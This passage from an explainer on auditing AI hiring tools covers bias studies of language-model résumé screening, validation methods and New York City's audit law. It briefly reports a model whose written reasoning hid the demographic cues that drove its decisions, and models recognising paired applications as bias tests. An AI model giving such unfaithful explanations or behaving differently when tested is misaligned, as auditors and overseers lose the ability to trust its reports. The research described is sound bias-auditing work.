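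The ordinary two-sample test gives a *z* of only 1.3 for the same selection rates, because it treats the two sets of applications as separate pools of people and allows for the possibility that one pool happened to be stronger. Matching rules out this possibility, so a matched test can detect a much smaller gap than an audit of the same number of real applicants.

The impact ratio in this example is 222/242 = 0.92, but the four-fifths rule is the wrong test. The applications differ only in the name, so the employer cannot attribute any of the gap to qualifications.

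An auditor who submits each résumé under several pairs of names should average the differences for each résumé before testing them. Otherwise 500 résumés with four pairs each would count as 2,000 independent observations. Gao and colleagues likewise averaged the four pairs for each job posting.

### What researchers have found in language models

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. They added names to 554 résumés, compared these with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the 10% of résumés closest to each description. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%, according to their later summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional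 bias in AI resume screening* (2025). Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and women's in 11.1%.

Each test covered one model and one occupation, so those percentages measure how often a group came out ahead, not by how much. Embedding models work quite differently from a chat model that an employer asks to rate a candidate.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. Instead of making exact copies, they assigned work experience, education, skills and names at random, so that qualifications would average out across groups. Compared with White men, on a scale from 0 to 100:

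| | Difference in score | Difference in chance of scoring 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

About 35% of all résumés scored 80 or more. Black applicants as a group scored only 0.07 points below White applicants, so a test of race alone would have almost missed the penalty for Black men. The researchers later tested four more models and report in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) that all four favored women and most penalized Black men.

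Gaebler and colleagues used more realistic material and got a different result for race. They made eight versions of each teaching application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, and had eight models rate them from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White applicants. The pattern held for GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, or substituted a mostly White school district in West Virginia.

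Gao and colleagues argue that the direction of the gap changed between generations of models. They gave 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 the same 24,024 pairs of applications for entry-level jobs and asked them to answer yes or no to a phone screen. Only GPT-3.5, the one model from 2023, favored White names, by 2.1 points. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favored Black names, by at most 3.0 points. GPT-3.5 also favored men, while most of the later models favored women.

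The researchers suggest that alignment, the training developers use to shape a model's behavior, overcorrected an earlier bias. That is plausible, but one model is weak evidence about a whole generation, and studies by An and colleagues and by Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored women, the opposite of this result. The studies used different tests and possibly different versions of the model, which may explain the disagreement.

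In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed that the prompt can greatly affect how a model treats different groups. With a simple prompt that included a warning against discrimination, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet treated the groups almost equally. When they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always favoring Black over White candidates and women over men.

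Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and in none of them did the model's written reasoning mention race or gender. An auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the problem, so auditors have to compare decisions.

The most recent test, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), covered three commercial models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two that anyone can download (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race or gender was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from 0.5 points against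 Black names to 0.2 points in their favor.

This is good evidence that a name alone has little effect on these models when the instructions are short and the candidate is a clear case. It is weaker evidence about real screening, because Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 base profiles for hiring. The very narrow interval suggests that few of those profiles were borderline, so changing the name could rarely change the decision. Gao and colleagues used 6,006 job postings and found that Qwen3.5 favored Black names by 1.0 point. Vohra and Ravikiran also left out the company details and strict selection that produced the large gaps in 2025, so those gaps may still exist in newer models.

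### Why the results disagree

| Study | Models | Output | Black compared with White applicants | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Similarity to the job description | Mostly worse | Worse or equal in most tests |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Score from 0 to 100 | Men worse, women better | Better |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Eight models from 2023–24 | Rating from 1 to 5 | Generally better | Better |
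| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models, realistic prompts | Yes or no to an interview | Better | Better |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models from 2023–26 | Yes or no to a phone screen | Worse in the 2023 model, then better or equal | Worse in the 2023 model, then mostly better |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five models from 2026 | Rating, decision and ranking | No significant gap | No significant gap |
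| Keita and colleagues | Five older models | Salary estimate | Varies by model | Lower |

Differences between models explain only some of this. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier studies of résumé screening by the same version of GPT-3.5. One group of researchers found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found none.

Wilson and Caliskan found that changing how they matched names by frequency could reverse which race had the advantage in most tests. In their main comparison, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the makeup of the US population, so some of the apparent racial gap may be a response to rare names. The same problem affects other signals. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Tonneau and colleagues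 ran more than 14.8 million prompts and found that both the size and the direction of bias depended on which cue they used for a group.

The same model can favor women in one task and men in another, so an auditor should test the output that the employer uses. When Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to choose the stronger of two candidates, it picked the woman 54.8% of the time. When Keita and colleagues asked it to estimate salaries, its average for the male version of a White applicant's résumé was $899 higher than for the female version, though some of that gap came from the different adjectives.

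Earlier research on charitable aid found that models rated minority applicants higher when scoring requests one at a time, but ranked some minority groups lower when comparing requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring and did not find it. They estimate that any penalty for Black names in their hiring rankings was at most about 0.05 of a place in a list of four. However, their rankings allowed ties, and a tool that must rank candidates in strict order might behave differently.

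Side-by-side comparisons of otherwise identical applications are a poor test. The five models gave tied ranks every time, whether the candidates differed by race or only by a hobby. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models to describe the purpose of these requests, 89% of the answers described them as tests of fairness or bias. No answer did so when the applications were submitted one at a time. Auditors can therefore submit applications individually, or mix candidates of different quality and rotate the names among them.

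**The order of candidates.** When a tool compares candidates, their order can matter more than their gender. Yin and colleagues first tested whether a model tended to pick the first or the second of two similar candidates of the same sex. When they then paired a man with a woman, GPT-4o-mini still picked the candidate in the favored position 92.8% of the time. All three models they tested on résumés tended to pick the first candidate when the candidates were strong and a later one when they were weak.

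Those figures exaggerate the effect on an ordinary pool, because the researchers chose closely matched résumés whose order had already changed the model's choice. Vohra and Ravikiran found a much smaller effect when candidates varied in quality. Being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 of a place in a list of four. That was about twice the largest effect of race or gender in their rankings, but the data were too imprecise to establish which effect was really larger.

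An auditor should submit every comparison in both orders, so that neither group benefits from its position. A preference can still stay hidden, because if the model always picks the first candidate, each person is chosen half the time, whatever the model's underlying preference. Yin and colleagues recommend raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, and repeating the comparison many times. A weak preference then appears as an uneven split.

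The effects of a prompt are hard to predict. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, adding information about Meta to the prompt produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when three leading models answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed the gaps, but adding the top-10% instruction brought them back. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's description of itself, which the researchers suspected was responsible, made little difference.

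The cutoff affects a name penalty in the same way as it affects an impact ratio. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and a Black name always costs one point:

| Cutoff | Pass rate with a White name | Pass rate with a Black name | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97.7% | 97.1% | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 50.0% | 46.0% | 4.0 | 0.92 |
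| 70 | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.5 | 0.79 |

The penalty almost disappears at a cutoff of 30, but at 70 a Black name lowers an applicant's chance of passing by about a fifth. An auditor who tests with a lenient prompt can easily clear a tool that an employer will use to pick the top 2%.

### What identical applications leave out

A matched-application test measures differential treatment, meaning that the tool responds differently to the same application because of a group signal. Disparate impact is broader. To see the difference, write *f(x, n)* for the tool's decision on an application with contents *x* and name *n*, where *w* is a typical White name and *b* a typical Black name. The gap in selection rates between real White and Black applicants then has two parts:

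*s(W)* − *s(B)* = Σ *P(x | W)* · [*f(x, w)* − *f(x, b)*] + Σ [*P(x | W)* − *P(x | B)*] · *f(x, b)*.

A matched test estimates the first sum, which is the effect of the name on otherwise identical applications. The second sum is the effect of differences in what the two groups' applications contain, and the test sets it to zero by design.

Duke Power's diploma rule would have passed a matched-application test. It treated any two men with the same schooling alike, so changing the name on an application would not have affected the result. Its disparate impact came entirely from the racial gap in who had a diploma.

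Conversely, a tool can have an impact ratio of 1.00 and still reject some people because of their names. Suppose White applicants pass at 40%, and Black applicants are strong enough on average that they would pass at 45% under White names. If having a Black name lowers their pass rate by five percentage points, they also pass at 40%.

Gaebler and colleagues found that the two measures gave different results in real applications. When they set the passing rating at 4, GPT-3.5 passed White applicants more often than Black or Hispanic applicants, even though it tended to favor minority names in the matched test. The estimates of those differences were imprecise, and the differences reversed when the passing rating was 5. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signals barely changed the impact ratios, partly because the rest of the application still contained a lot of information about race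 and gender.

A gap in a matched test is still harder to defend than a low impact ratio, because no job requires a particular kind of name. Title VII also protects White and male applicants, so the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found in favor of Black and female candidates would also create legal risk. Hiding names from the tool removes their direct effect, but other signals can take their place. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, models given no name still favored candidates who listed an affiliation with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory.

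Names are also imperfect signals of race. Keita and colleagues note that they convey education, income and citizenship, so a tool that marks down a distinctively Black name may be reacting partly to social class. An applicant with that name loses out either way, but the result may not apply to a Black applicant with a different name. Researchers usually pick the most distinctive names they can find, but many Black Americans have names that are also common among White Americans. The average effect of a name on real Black applicants is therefore probably smaller than in the test, and the test does not measure the effect of dialect, clubs or neighborhood.

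None of these studies tested a commercial hiring product as employers use it. The researchers built their own screeners from general-purpose models, so their results are a reason to test commercial products but can't replace those tests. A matched test also measures only the tool's output, not whether recruiters follow it.

The method also depends on holding the application fixed, but real applicants change theirs. Someone who expects a tool to score her lower because of her name may shorten it, leave out a club, have a language model rewrite her résumé or ask a friend at the company to recommend her. The test measures how the tool would treat her if she did none of those things.

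## Checking job-relatedness and looking for a fairer alternative

Once an audit finds a gap, the auditor has to check whether the tool's scores are related to job performance. A coding test that passes fewer women than men may identify the people who can do the work, or it may reward practice at puzzles that never come up on the job. Even if the scores predict performance, a less discriminatory alternative may exist.

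### Three kinds of evidence

The Uniform Guidelines recognize three kinds of validation evidence, which the Office of Legal Counsel defines in a footnote to its opinion:

| Kind | What the employer has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test represents important parts of the job | A translator translates a page |
| Criterion | Scores predict, or correlate with, important elements of work behavior | Call-center agents with higher scores resolve more calls |
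| Construct | The test measures a characteristic that matters for the job | A questionnaire measures carefulness, and careful bookkeepers make fewer errors |

Content evidence suits work samples but not a model that combines hundreds of résumé features, because nobody could show that those features represent the job. Construct evidence must show both that the score measures a trait and that the trait matters for the work. Psychological research may support the claim that a set of games measures a trait, but a laboratory study does not show who will do well in a particular job. Criterion evidence is usually the most practical for a machine-learning tool, because the auditor needs only the scores and a record of later performance.

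### Scoring the same person twice

Before studying performance, an auditor can run a cheaper check by scoring the same person twice and comparing the results. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) did this in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality* for Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer personality from a résumé or social media profile. They bought ordinary subscriptions for about $3,000 and submitted material from 94 technical graduate students at New York University. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that both ranked the students in the same order.

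| Tool | Versions compared | Correlation, from the least to the most stable trait |
|---|---|---|
| Humantic AI | Résumé as a PDF or a Word file | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Crystal | Résumé as a PDF or plain text | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Crystal | Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 |
| Humantic AI | Résumé with or without a LinkedIn address | 0.08 to 0.69 |

A standard textbook sets 0.90 as the bare minimum for decisions about individuals. Also, once Humantic AI had seen an email address next to a LinkedIn address, it gave that email address the same personality profile every time, no matter how different the next résumé was.

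Unstable scores also limit how well a tool can predict performance. Under the usual model of measurement error, the correlation between scores and performance cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between two versions of the score. For Crystal's least stable trait, that ceiling is √0.23, or 0.48. Scores this unstable could still have some predictive value. But Rhea and colleagues are right that neither product was fit for high-stakes decisions, since an applicant's result could depend on which document the employer uploaded. The tests took place in 2020 and 2021, so they are weak evidence about either product today. The same method can still be used on any tool that accepts trial applications.

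### A simple criterion study

If the scores are stable, the auditor can compare them with performance:

1. Choose a measure of performance in advance, and keep the scores away from the supervisors who will rate the new employees.
2. After a year, say, calculate the correlation between scores and performance separately for each group.
3. Compare how well people from different groups perform when they had the same score.

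Suppose the correlation is 0.30 among 200 White employees (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.42) and 0.10 among 100 Black employees (−0.10 to 0.29). The difference between the correlations is not statistically significant (*z* = 1.7), so the data are not enough to conclude that the tool works less well for Black employees. Few employers hire 300 people into one job in a year, so most studies of this kind will be inconclusive about differences between groups.

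The third step can also show that the tool underrates Black applicants, for example when Black employees who scored 60 perform as well as White employees who scored 70. A cutoff of 65 will then reject some Black applicants who would have done better than some of the White applicants it passes.

All of this depends on the performance measure. If supervisors underrate Black employees, a tool that underrates Black applicants will look accurate. *Fairness Is Not Enough* describes research by Sariola and colleagues on age discrimination, in which classifiers appeared unbiased by the usual measures but still had a 10-point disparity after the researchers corrected the biased data they were using as the truth. Sales figures and error counts depend less on a supervisor's opinion, but a manager can still skew them by giving some people better territories or easier work.

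### Applicants the employer never hired

An employer sees performance only for the people it hired, which makes a good tool look worse than it is. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.40 with performance among all applicants, and the employer hires the top 20% by score. Those people have similar scores, so the scores explain less of the difference between them. If *r* is the correlation among all applicants and *u* is the spread of scores among the people hired, divided by the spread among all applicants, then the correlation among the people hired is

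*r·u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

For the top 20%, *u* is 0.47, and the correlation falls from 0.40 to 0.20. An auditor can run the formula backward to estimate the original figure. But this assumes that scores predict performance equally well among the people the tool rejected, and the employer has no performance data on them. It also assumes that the employer hired on the score alone. If the employer hired low scorers only when they greatly impressed an interviewer, those hires may perform very well and make the tool look useless.

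The same gap in the data affects how vendors build tools. Many models are trained on data about current employees, so they give higher scores to applicants who resemble people the employer has already chosen. Amazon's abandoned résumé screener, for example, marked down résumés containing the word "women's," as in the captain of a women's team. A criterion study might not reveal this, because the applicants such a model rejects never get a performance rating.

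Sarah Bana recommends the most direct solution, which is to let a random share of applicants past the screen. Suppose a tool rejects 1,000 people in a year. The employer draws 100 of them by lottery and interviews them along with the applicants the tool recommended, without telling the interviewers which group anyone came from. If 12 of the 100 get offers, the tool is rejecting about 120 people a year whom the interviewers would have wanted, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 70 to 200.

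The lottery requires extra interviews. If 20% of recommended applicants get offers, 100 interviews with them would have produced 20 offers rather than 12, so the employer needs about 40 more interviews to fill the same number of jobs. The sample will also include few people from smaller groups, so the employer has to repeat the lottery several times before comparing the tool's mistakes by race. Offers also reflect only the interviewers' opinions. To learn about performance, the employer has to hire some of the people its tool rejected and see how they do. The risk is modest for a sales job but not for an airline pilot's job, where the employer should still require everyone in the lottery to meet safety requirements.

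Some employers already have data from something like a lottery. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied a Fortune 500 firm that assigned applicants at random to recruiters, some much stricter than others. Comparing strict and lenient recruiters shows, without a new experiment, what happens to borderline applicants. The people strict recruiters selected did no better in later rounds than those lenient recruiters selected, so the extra strictness had not found better candidates.

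### Comparing models of similar accuracy

If the tool does predict performance, the auditor can then look for a less discriminatory alternative. Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate overall but choose different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that some of these models will have a greater disparate impact than others. A developer can produce these models by changing the inputs, the training sample, the settings or the outcome to predict. For instance, a model that predicts who will stay for two years will favor different people from one that predicts sales.

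In this example, the employer has performance data on 600 White and 400 Black people, none of whom were in the models' training data. Each model recommends its top 400.

| Model | White people recommended | Black people recommended | Impact ratio | Recommended people who performed well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 270 (45%) | 130 (32.5%) | 0.72 | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| B | 252 (42%) | 148 (37%) | 0.88 | 297 of 400 (74%) |
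| C | 240 (40%) | 160 (40%) | 1.00 | 264 of 400 (66%) |

A and B have almost the same share of good performers, but B has a much higher impact ratio. C's impact ratio is higher still, but its share of good performers is clearly lower. Chance could easily explain the difference of three good performers between A and B, but not the difference of 36 between A and C. B is therefore a good alternative to A, whereas switching to C would leave the employer with fewer good performers.

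The developer should then test B on new data. If the developer tried 500 models and kept the one with the best ratio, that ratio is probably partly luck and will tend to fall with the next group of applicants. The audit file should record how many models the developer tried and include the chart, because a plaintiff might find an alternative that the employer missed. Under the federal opinion of June 2026, the employer could still defend A by arguing that B's effectiveness was debatable.

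*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) goes further, arguing that an equally accurate and less discriminatory model almost always exists, so the law should require developers to make a reasonable search for one. The argument is plausible for a developer who has only tried to maximize accuracy, but less convincing for one who has already searched, because the remaining alternatives are more likely to resemble C.

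### Evidence on quality and diversity

In the classic study of this trade-off, published in 2008, the economists David Autor and David Scarborough examined a retailer whose 1,363 stores had replaced informal screening with a computerized personality test. Minority applicants scored lower on the test, but it had no measurable effect on minority hiring, probably because managers' informal judgments had already produced a similar gap. The average new employee also stayed at least 10% longer. An auditor who looked only at the test scores would have found a disparity but missed that the new process was no worse than the old one.

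About a decade later, Bo Cowgill ran a field experiment with a résumé-screening model for white-collar jobs. The candidates it selected were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and get an offer. Cowgill argued that a model can correct the bias in past decisions only if those decisions were inconsistent enough to let some of the disfavored applicants through. Otherwise the model has no evidence that they could do the job, which a lottery would deliberately provide.

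Li and colleagues offer newer evidence on how a model's design affects the result. Using the Fortune 500 firm's records for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, they compared its recruiters with two models. The standard model picks the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty, because the firm has more to learn from interviewing applicants whose chances are less certain. For example, suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20%, give or take 3 points, and another has 18%, give or take 10. The standard model ranks the first higher. The exploring model adds the margins, giving scores of 23% and 28%, and ranks the second higher.

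| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Estimated share of those selected who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model improved both quality and diversity compared with the recruiters. Its hiring success was five points lower than the standard model's, at least in the short run, so there was still a trade-off between the two algorithms. These figures are estimates from past records, not from a live system. They also measure whether the firm would hire someone, which depends on its interviewers' biases. For the small number of employees with performance ratings and promotion records, both models seemed to predict success better than a model that imitated the recruiters.

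### The 2021 audit of pymetrics

Pymetrics made the search for alternatives part of its normal process. For each client, it looked for the most predictive and least biased combination of game features. It then tested the resulting model on a "bias group" of typically more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each racial and gender category. If the impact ratio was below 0.8 for any group, the company did not release the model.

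Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, led the outside audit of this process in the summer of 2020. The contract, which Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, has posted online with the budget and final report, tried to protect the auditors' independence:

- Pymetrics paid the university through a research grant, in full, before it saw the findings.
- The auditors did not reveal their tests in advance, and they kept the right to publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem.
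- Wilson agreed not to work for a competitor.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the published account of the audit by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, concludes that pymetrics passed. The code calculated the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use race or gender to train the models. The auditors fed it manipulated employee data, as a dishonest client might, but could not get a biased model past the check. However, they found that the software let a data scientist skip the check and upload a model. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer to prevent this.

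The auditors agreed to a narrow scope and did not examine whether the games predict job performance, whether the models were fair to groups defined by more than one trait, such as Black women, or how pymetrics monitored models after release. They saw the code for seven completed projects but had the data for only one. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although Wilson and colleagues state that these four did not write or change the audit's methods or results.

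Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* considered the pymetrics audit much more thorough than one of HireVue, a video-interview vendor, whose auditor had only read documents about a single assessment. But it noted that the pymetrics audit disclosed no bias statistics for finished models. In *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, which offers a certification course for AI auditors, told HR Brew that, without common standards, reports like those from pymetrics and HireVue were not audits. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) still presents the pymetrics audit as an example of accountability done well.

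The audit was good evidence that pymetrics followed its stated procedure before releasing a model. Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact, which is consistent with the audit because the bias group came from past players around the world, not from the applicants for each job. Wilson and colleagues recognized this weakness and considered the company's later checks on real applicants a reasonable safeguard, but did not audit them. The 2026 results suggest that those checks did not catch or fix every problem.

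### Lawful design or race-conscious selection

Title VII's ban on adjusting scores by race or sex applies even when the adjustment would make them more accurate. If a tool underrates Black applicants by 10 points, the employer cannot add the points back. Giving the model an applicant's race as an input is open to the same objection, since two people with identical applications could then get different scores. The exploring model in Li and colleagues' main results did use race, ethnicity and gender. A version without them still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had, and would be much easier to defend.

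The law is less settled on whether an employer may choose model B over model A because B has a smaller gap. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even neutral actions intentional discrimination "when motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance." On that view, an employer that switches to B for that reason has discriminated against White applicants as a group, 18 fewer of whom get a recommendation. The EEOC moved in the same direction on June 30, 2026, when it withdrew its decades-old guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*.

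The case for allowing the choice is stronger under existing law. Every applicant faces the same model and the same cutoff, and nobody loses a result they had already earned. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court objected to New Haven discarding its exam after seeing who had passed, but said employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. Title VII also makes an employer liable for refusing a suitable alternative, so it would be strange if adopting one were illegal too. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative can be a sign of hidden discrimination.

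The objection is stronger against a developer who gives up accuracy to reach a fixed ratio, as an employer would by choosing C. Pymetrics was interested in testing combinations of race and gender, but Wilson and colleagues explain that it worried that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard regulators had not set could lead to a legal dispute.

An employer can reduce the risk by comparing models before scoring any real applicants, recording the evidence that the chosen model predicts performance as well as the others, and setting no target for the racial makeup of those who pass. An employer that already uses A can switch to B for the next vacancy. Rescoring people whom A has already passed would look much more like what New Haven did.

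## Reading a published audit, with New York City's record

People outside a company rarely see its applicant records, so they have to judge its hiring tool by whatever audit the company publishes. New York City has required employers to publish such audits since July 2023. The few dozen reports researchers have found are useful for learning how to read an audit, because they are all supposed to give the same kinds of figures and many have the same weaknesses.

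### What the law covers

The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* in November of that year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, added the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or rank candidates for a job or promotion, if it serves to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the rule, that happens in only three situations:

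1. The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
2. The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other information, including a person's decision.

The law covers a résumé-scoring tool if an employer gives its score 40% of the weight, a recruiter's rating 30% and years of experience 30%. If the employer changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the law no longer covers the tool, although the scores stay the same. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can properly consider themselves exempt as long as managers play the predominant role. The law also exempts point systems whose weights a person set by hand, and fixed rules like Duke Power's diploma requirement.

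An employer that uses a covered tool has these duties:

| Subject | What the law and rule require |
|---|---|
| Audit | An independent auditor must have audited the tool within the past year |
| Groups | Impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website with the audit date, the source of the data, the number of people of unknown race or sex, each group's size, rate and ratio, and the date the employer began using the tool |
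| Notice | At least ten business days' warning to candidates who live in the city, including which characteristics the tool will assess; a notice on the careers page is enough |
| Penalties | Up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, with each day of use a separate violation |

Under New York City's rule, an auditor is not independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a financial interest in either. The rule requires no license or training, and it allows the employer or vendor to choose and pay the auditor.

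The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so it lets an employer keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, or check whether the scores predict job performance. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the law does not require the employer to provide one. Some auditors do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam and colleagues, 2024), written by auditors who publish reports under the law, describes adding a review of the client's governance and a risk assessment.

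### The city's model audit, line by line

The rule includes a model audit of a résumé screener. The figures are the city's illustration, not a real employer's results, but real reports are supposed to contain the same columns. These are some of its rows:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
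| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| Hispanic men | 205 | 90 | 43.9% | 0.841 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |
| Unknown race or sex | 250 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The data come from a vendor that collected them from several employers. A reader cannot tell how many of the people in the data applied to the employer that posts the audit. It may be that none did, because an employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other companies' data. An employer that has used the tool must contribute its own records to a pooled audit, but the rule sets no minimum share. The model audit also does not identify the jobs, and pooling different jobs can hide large gaps, as it did in the pymetrics data.

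The tool screens résumés before interviews, and the rule lets an auditor count as "selected" either the people who moved forward or the people to whom the tool gave a certain classification. The two counts will differ if recruiters reject some of the people the tool recommends. As Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rule doesn't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

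Readers can find a mistake in the Hispanic figures by adding up the columns. The 205 men and 190 women make 395 people, of whom 172 were selected, but the row for all Hispanic applicants lists 408 people, of whom 204 were selected. Adding 13 people cannot add 32 selections. The smaller figures are probably right, because they fit the model's totals for men and women. If so, the Hispanic impact ratio is 0.84 rather than 0.97, and the gap with White applicants is statistically significant (*z* = 2.6).

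The ratio for Black applicants is above four-fifths, but that gap is statistically significant too (*z* = 2.6). The rule does not require a significance test, so readers have to run their own from the counts.

The audit leaves out 250 people of unknown race or sex, about 9% of everyone the tool assessed, and does not include the number who passed. If Black applicants are as common among them as among the rest, about 38 of the 250 are Black. Assuming the White pass rate is accurate, the ratio for Black applicants could then be as low as 0.77, if none of the 38 passed, or as high as 0.94, if all of them did.

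The only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, and it would have been 0.90 if one more of the 17 had passed. The rule lets an auditor omit this ratio because the group makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still explain the omission and give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can work out the ratio.

A percentage cutoff is a poor way to guard against small samples. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900 people, which is plenty for a reliable test. In the city's second example, an audit of 168 people whom a tool scored for "culture fit," the auditor could not omit a group of four men.

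The tables do not include dates. A published summary must give the date of the audit, but the rule does not expressly require it to state the period the data cover or the version of the model.

### What real audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analyzed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, and these covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Many reports lacked basic information:

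| Problem | How common it was |
|---|---|
| No date of first use, which the rule requires | 86% of audits |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| No identifiable job | 62% of audits |
| An impact ratio above 1, which the rule's formula makes impossible | 54% of audits |
| Test data instead of real applicants | 16% of reports |

About half of the audits (53%) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and there could be more low ratios because some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go if all of these applicants belonged to the group in question and failed. Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same demographic makeup as the others, 28% could be.

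Some of the test data had no plausible connection to the tool's real effects. In one case, the scores came from a random number generator. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. A dashboard for the vendor Beamery, also based only on test data, showed every result in green.

JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. That may be legal, since the rule allows pooled data. But someone applying to JetBlue cannot learn from such a report how JetBlue's own applicants fared.

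Older results are also hard to track. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools.

### A checklist

These questions apply to any published audit of a hiring tool, in New York or elsewhere:

| Question | Reason for doubt |
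|---|---|
| Whose applicants are in the data? | Pooled data with no separate count for this employer |
| Which jobs does the audit cover? | No job named, or very different jobs added together |
| Which dates and which version of the tool? | Data from before the vendor last changed the model |
| Which stage, and what counts as passing? | A scoring rate, at an employer that interviews far fewer than half of its applicants |
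| Are these real applicants? | Test data for a tool that has been in use for years |
| How many people are of unknown race or sex? | A large number, with no selection rate for them |
| Which groups are missing? | Omitted ratios with no counts from which to calculate them |
| Do the figures agree? | Totals that differ between tables, or ratios above 1 |
| How certain are the gaps? | Ratios without counts, so that nobody can test them |
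| Who was the auditor? | A firm that also sells the client advice or software |
| What does the employer conclude? | "Free of bias," or a "pass" against a standard the auditor wrote |

If a report does not answer the first four questions, its ratios may have little to do with the employer that posted it. A job seeker can only notice this, but a large customer, a union or a regulator can ask for the full audit, since the law requires employers to publish only a summary.

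### Employers that publish nothing

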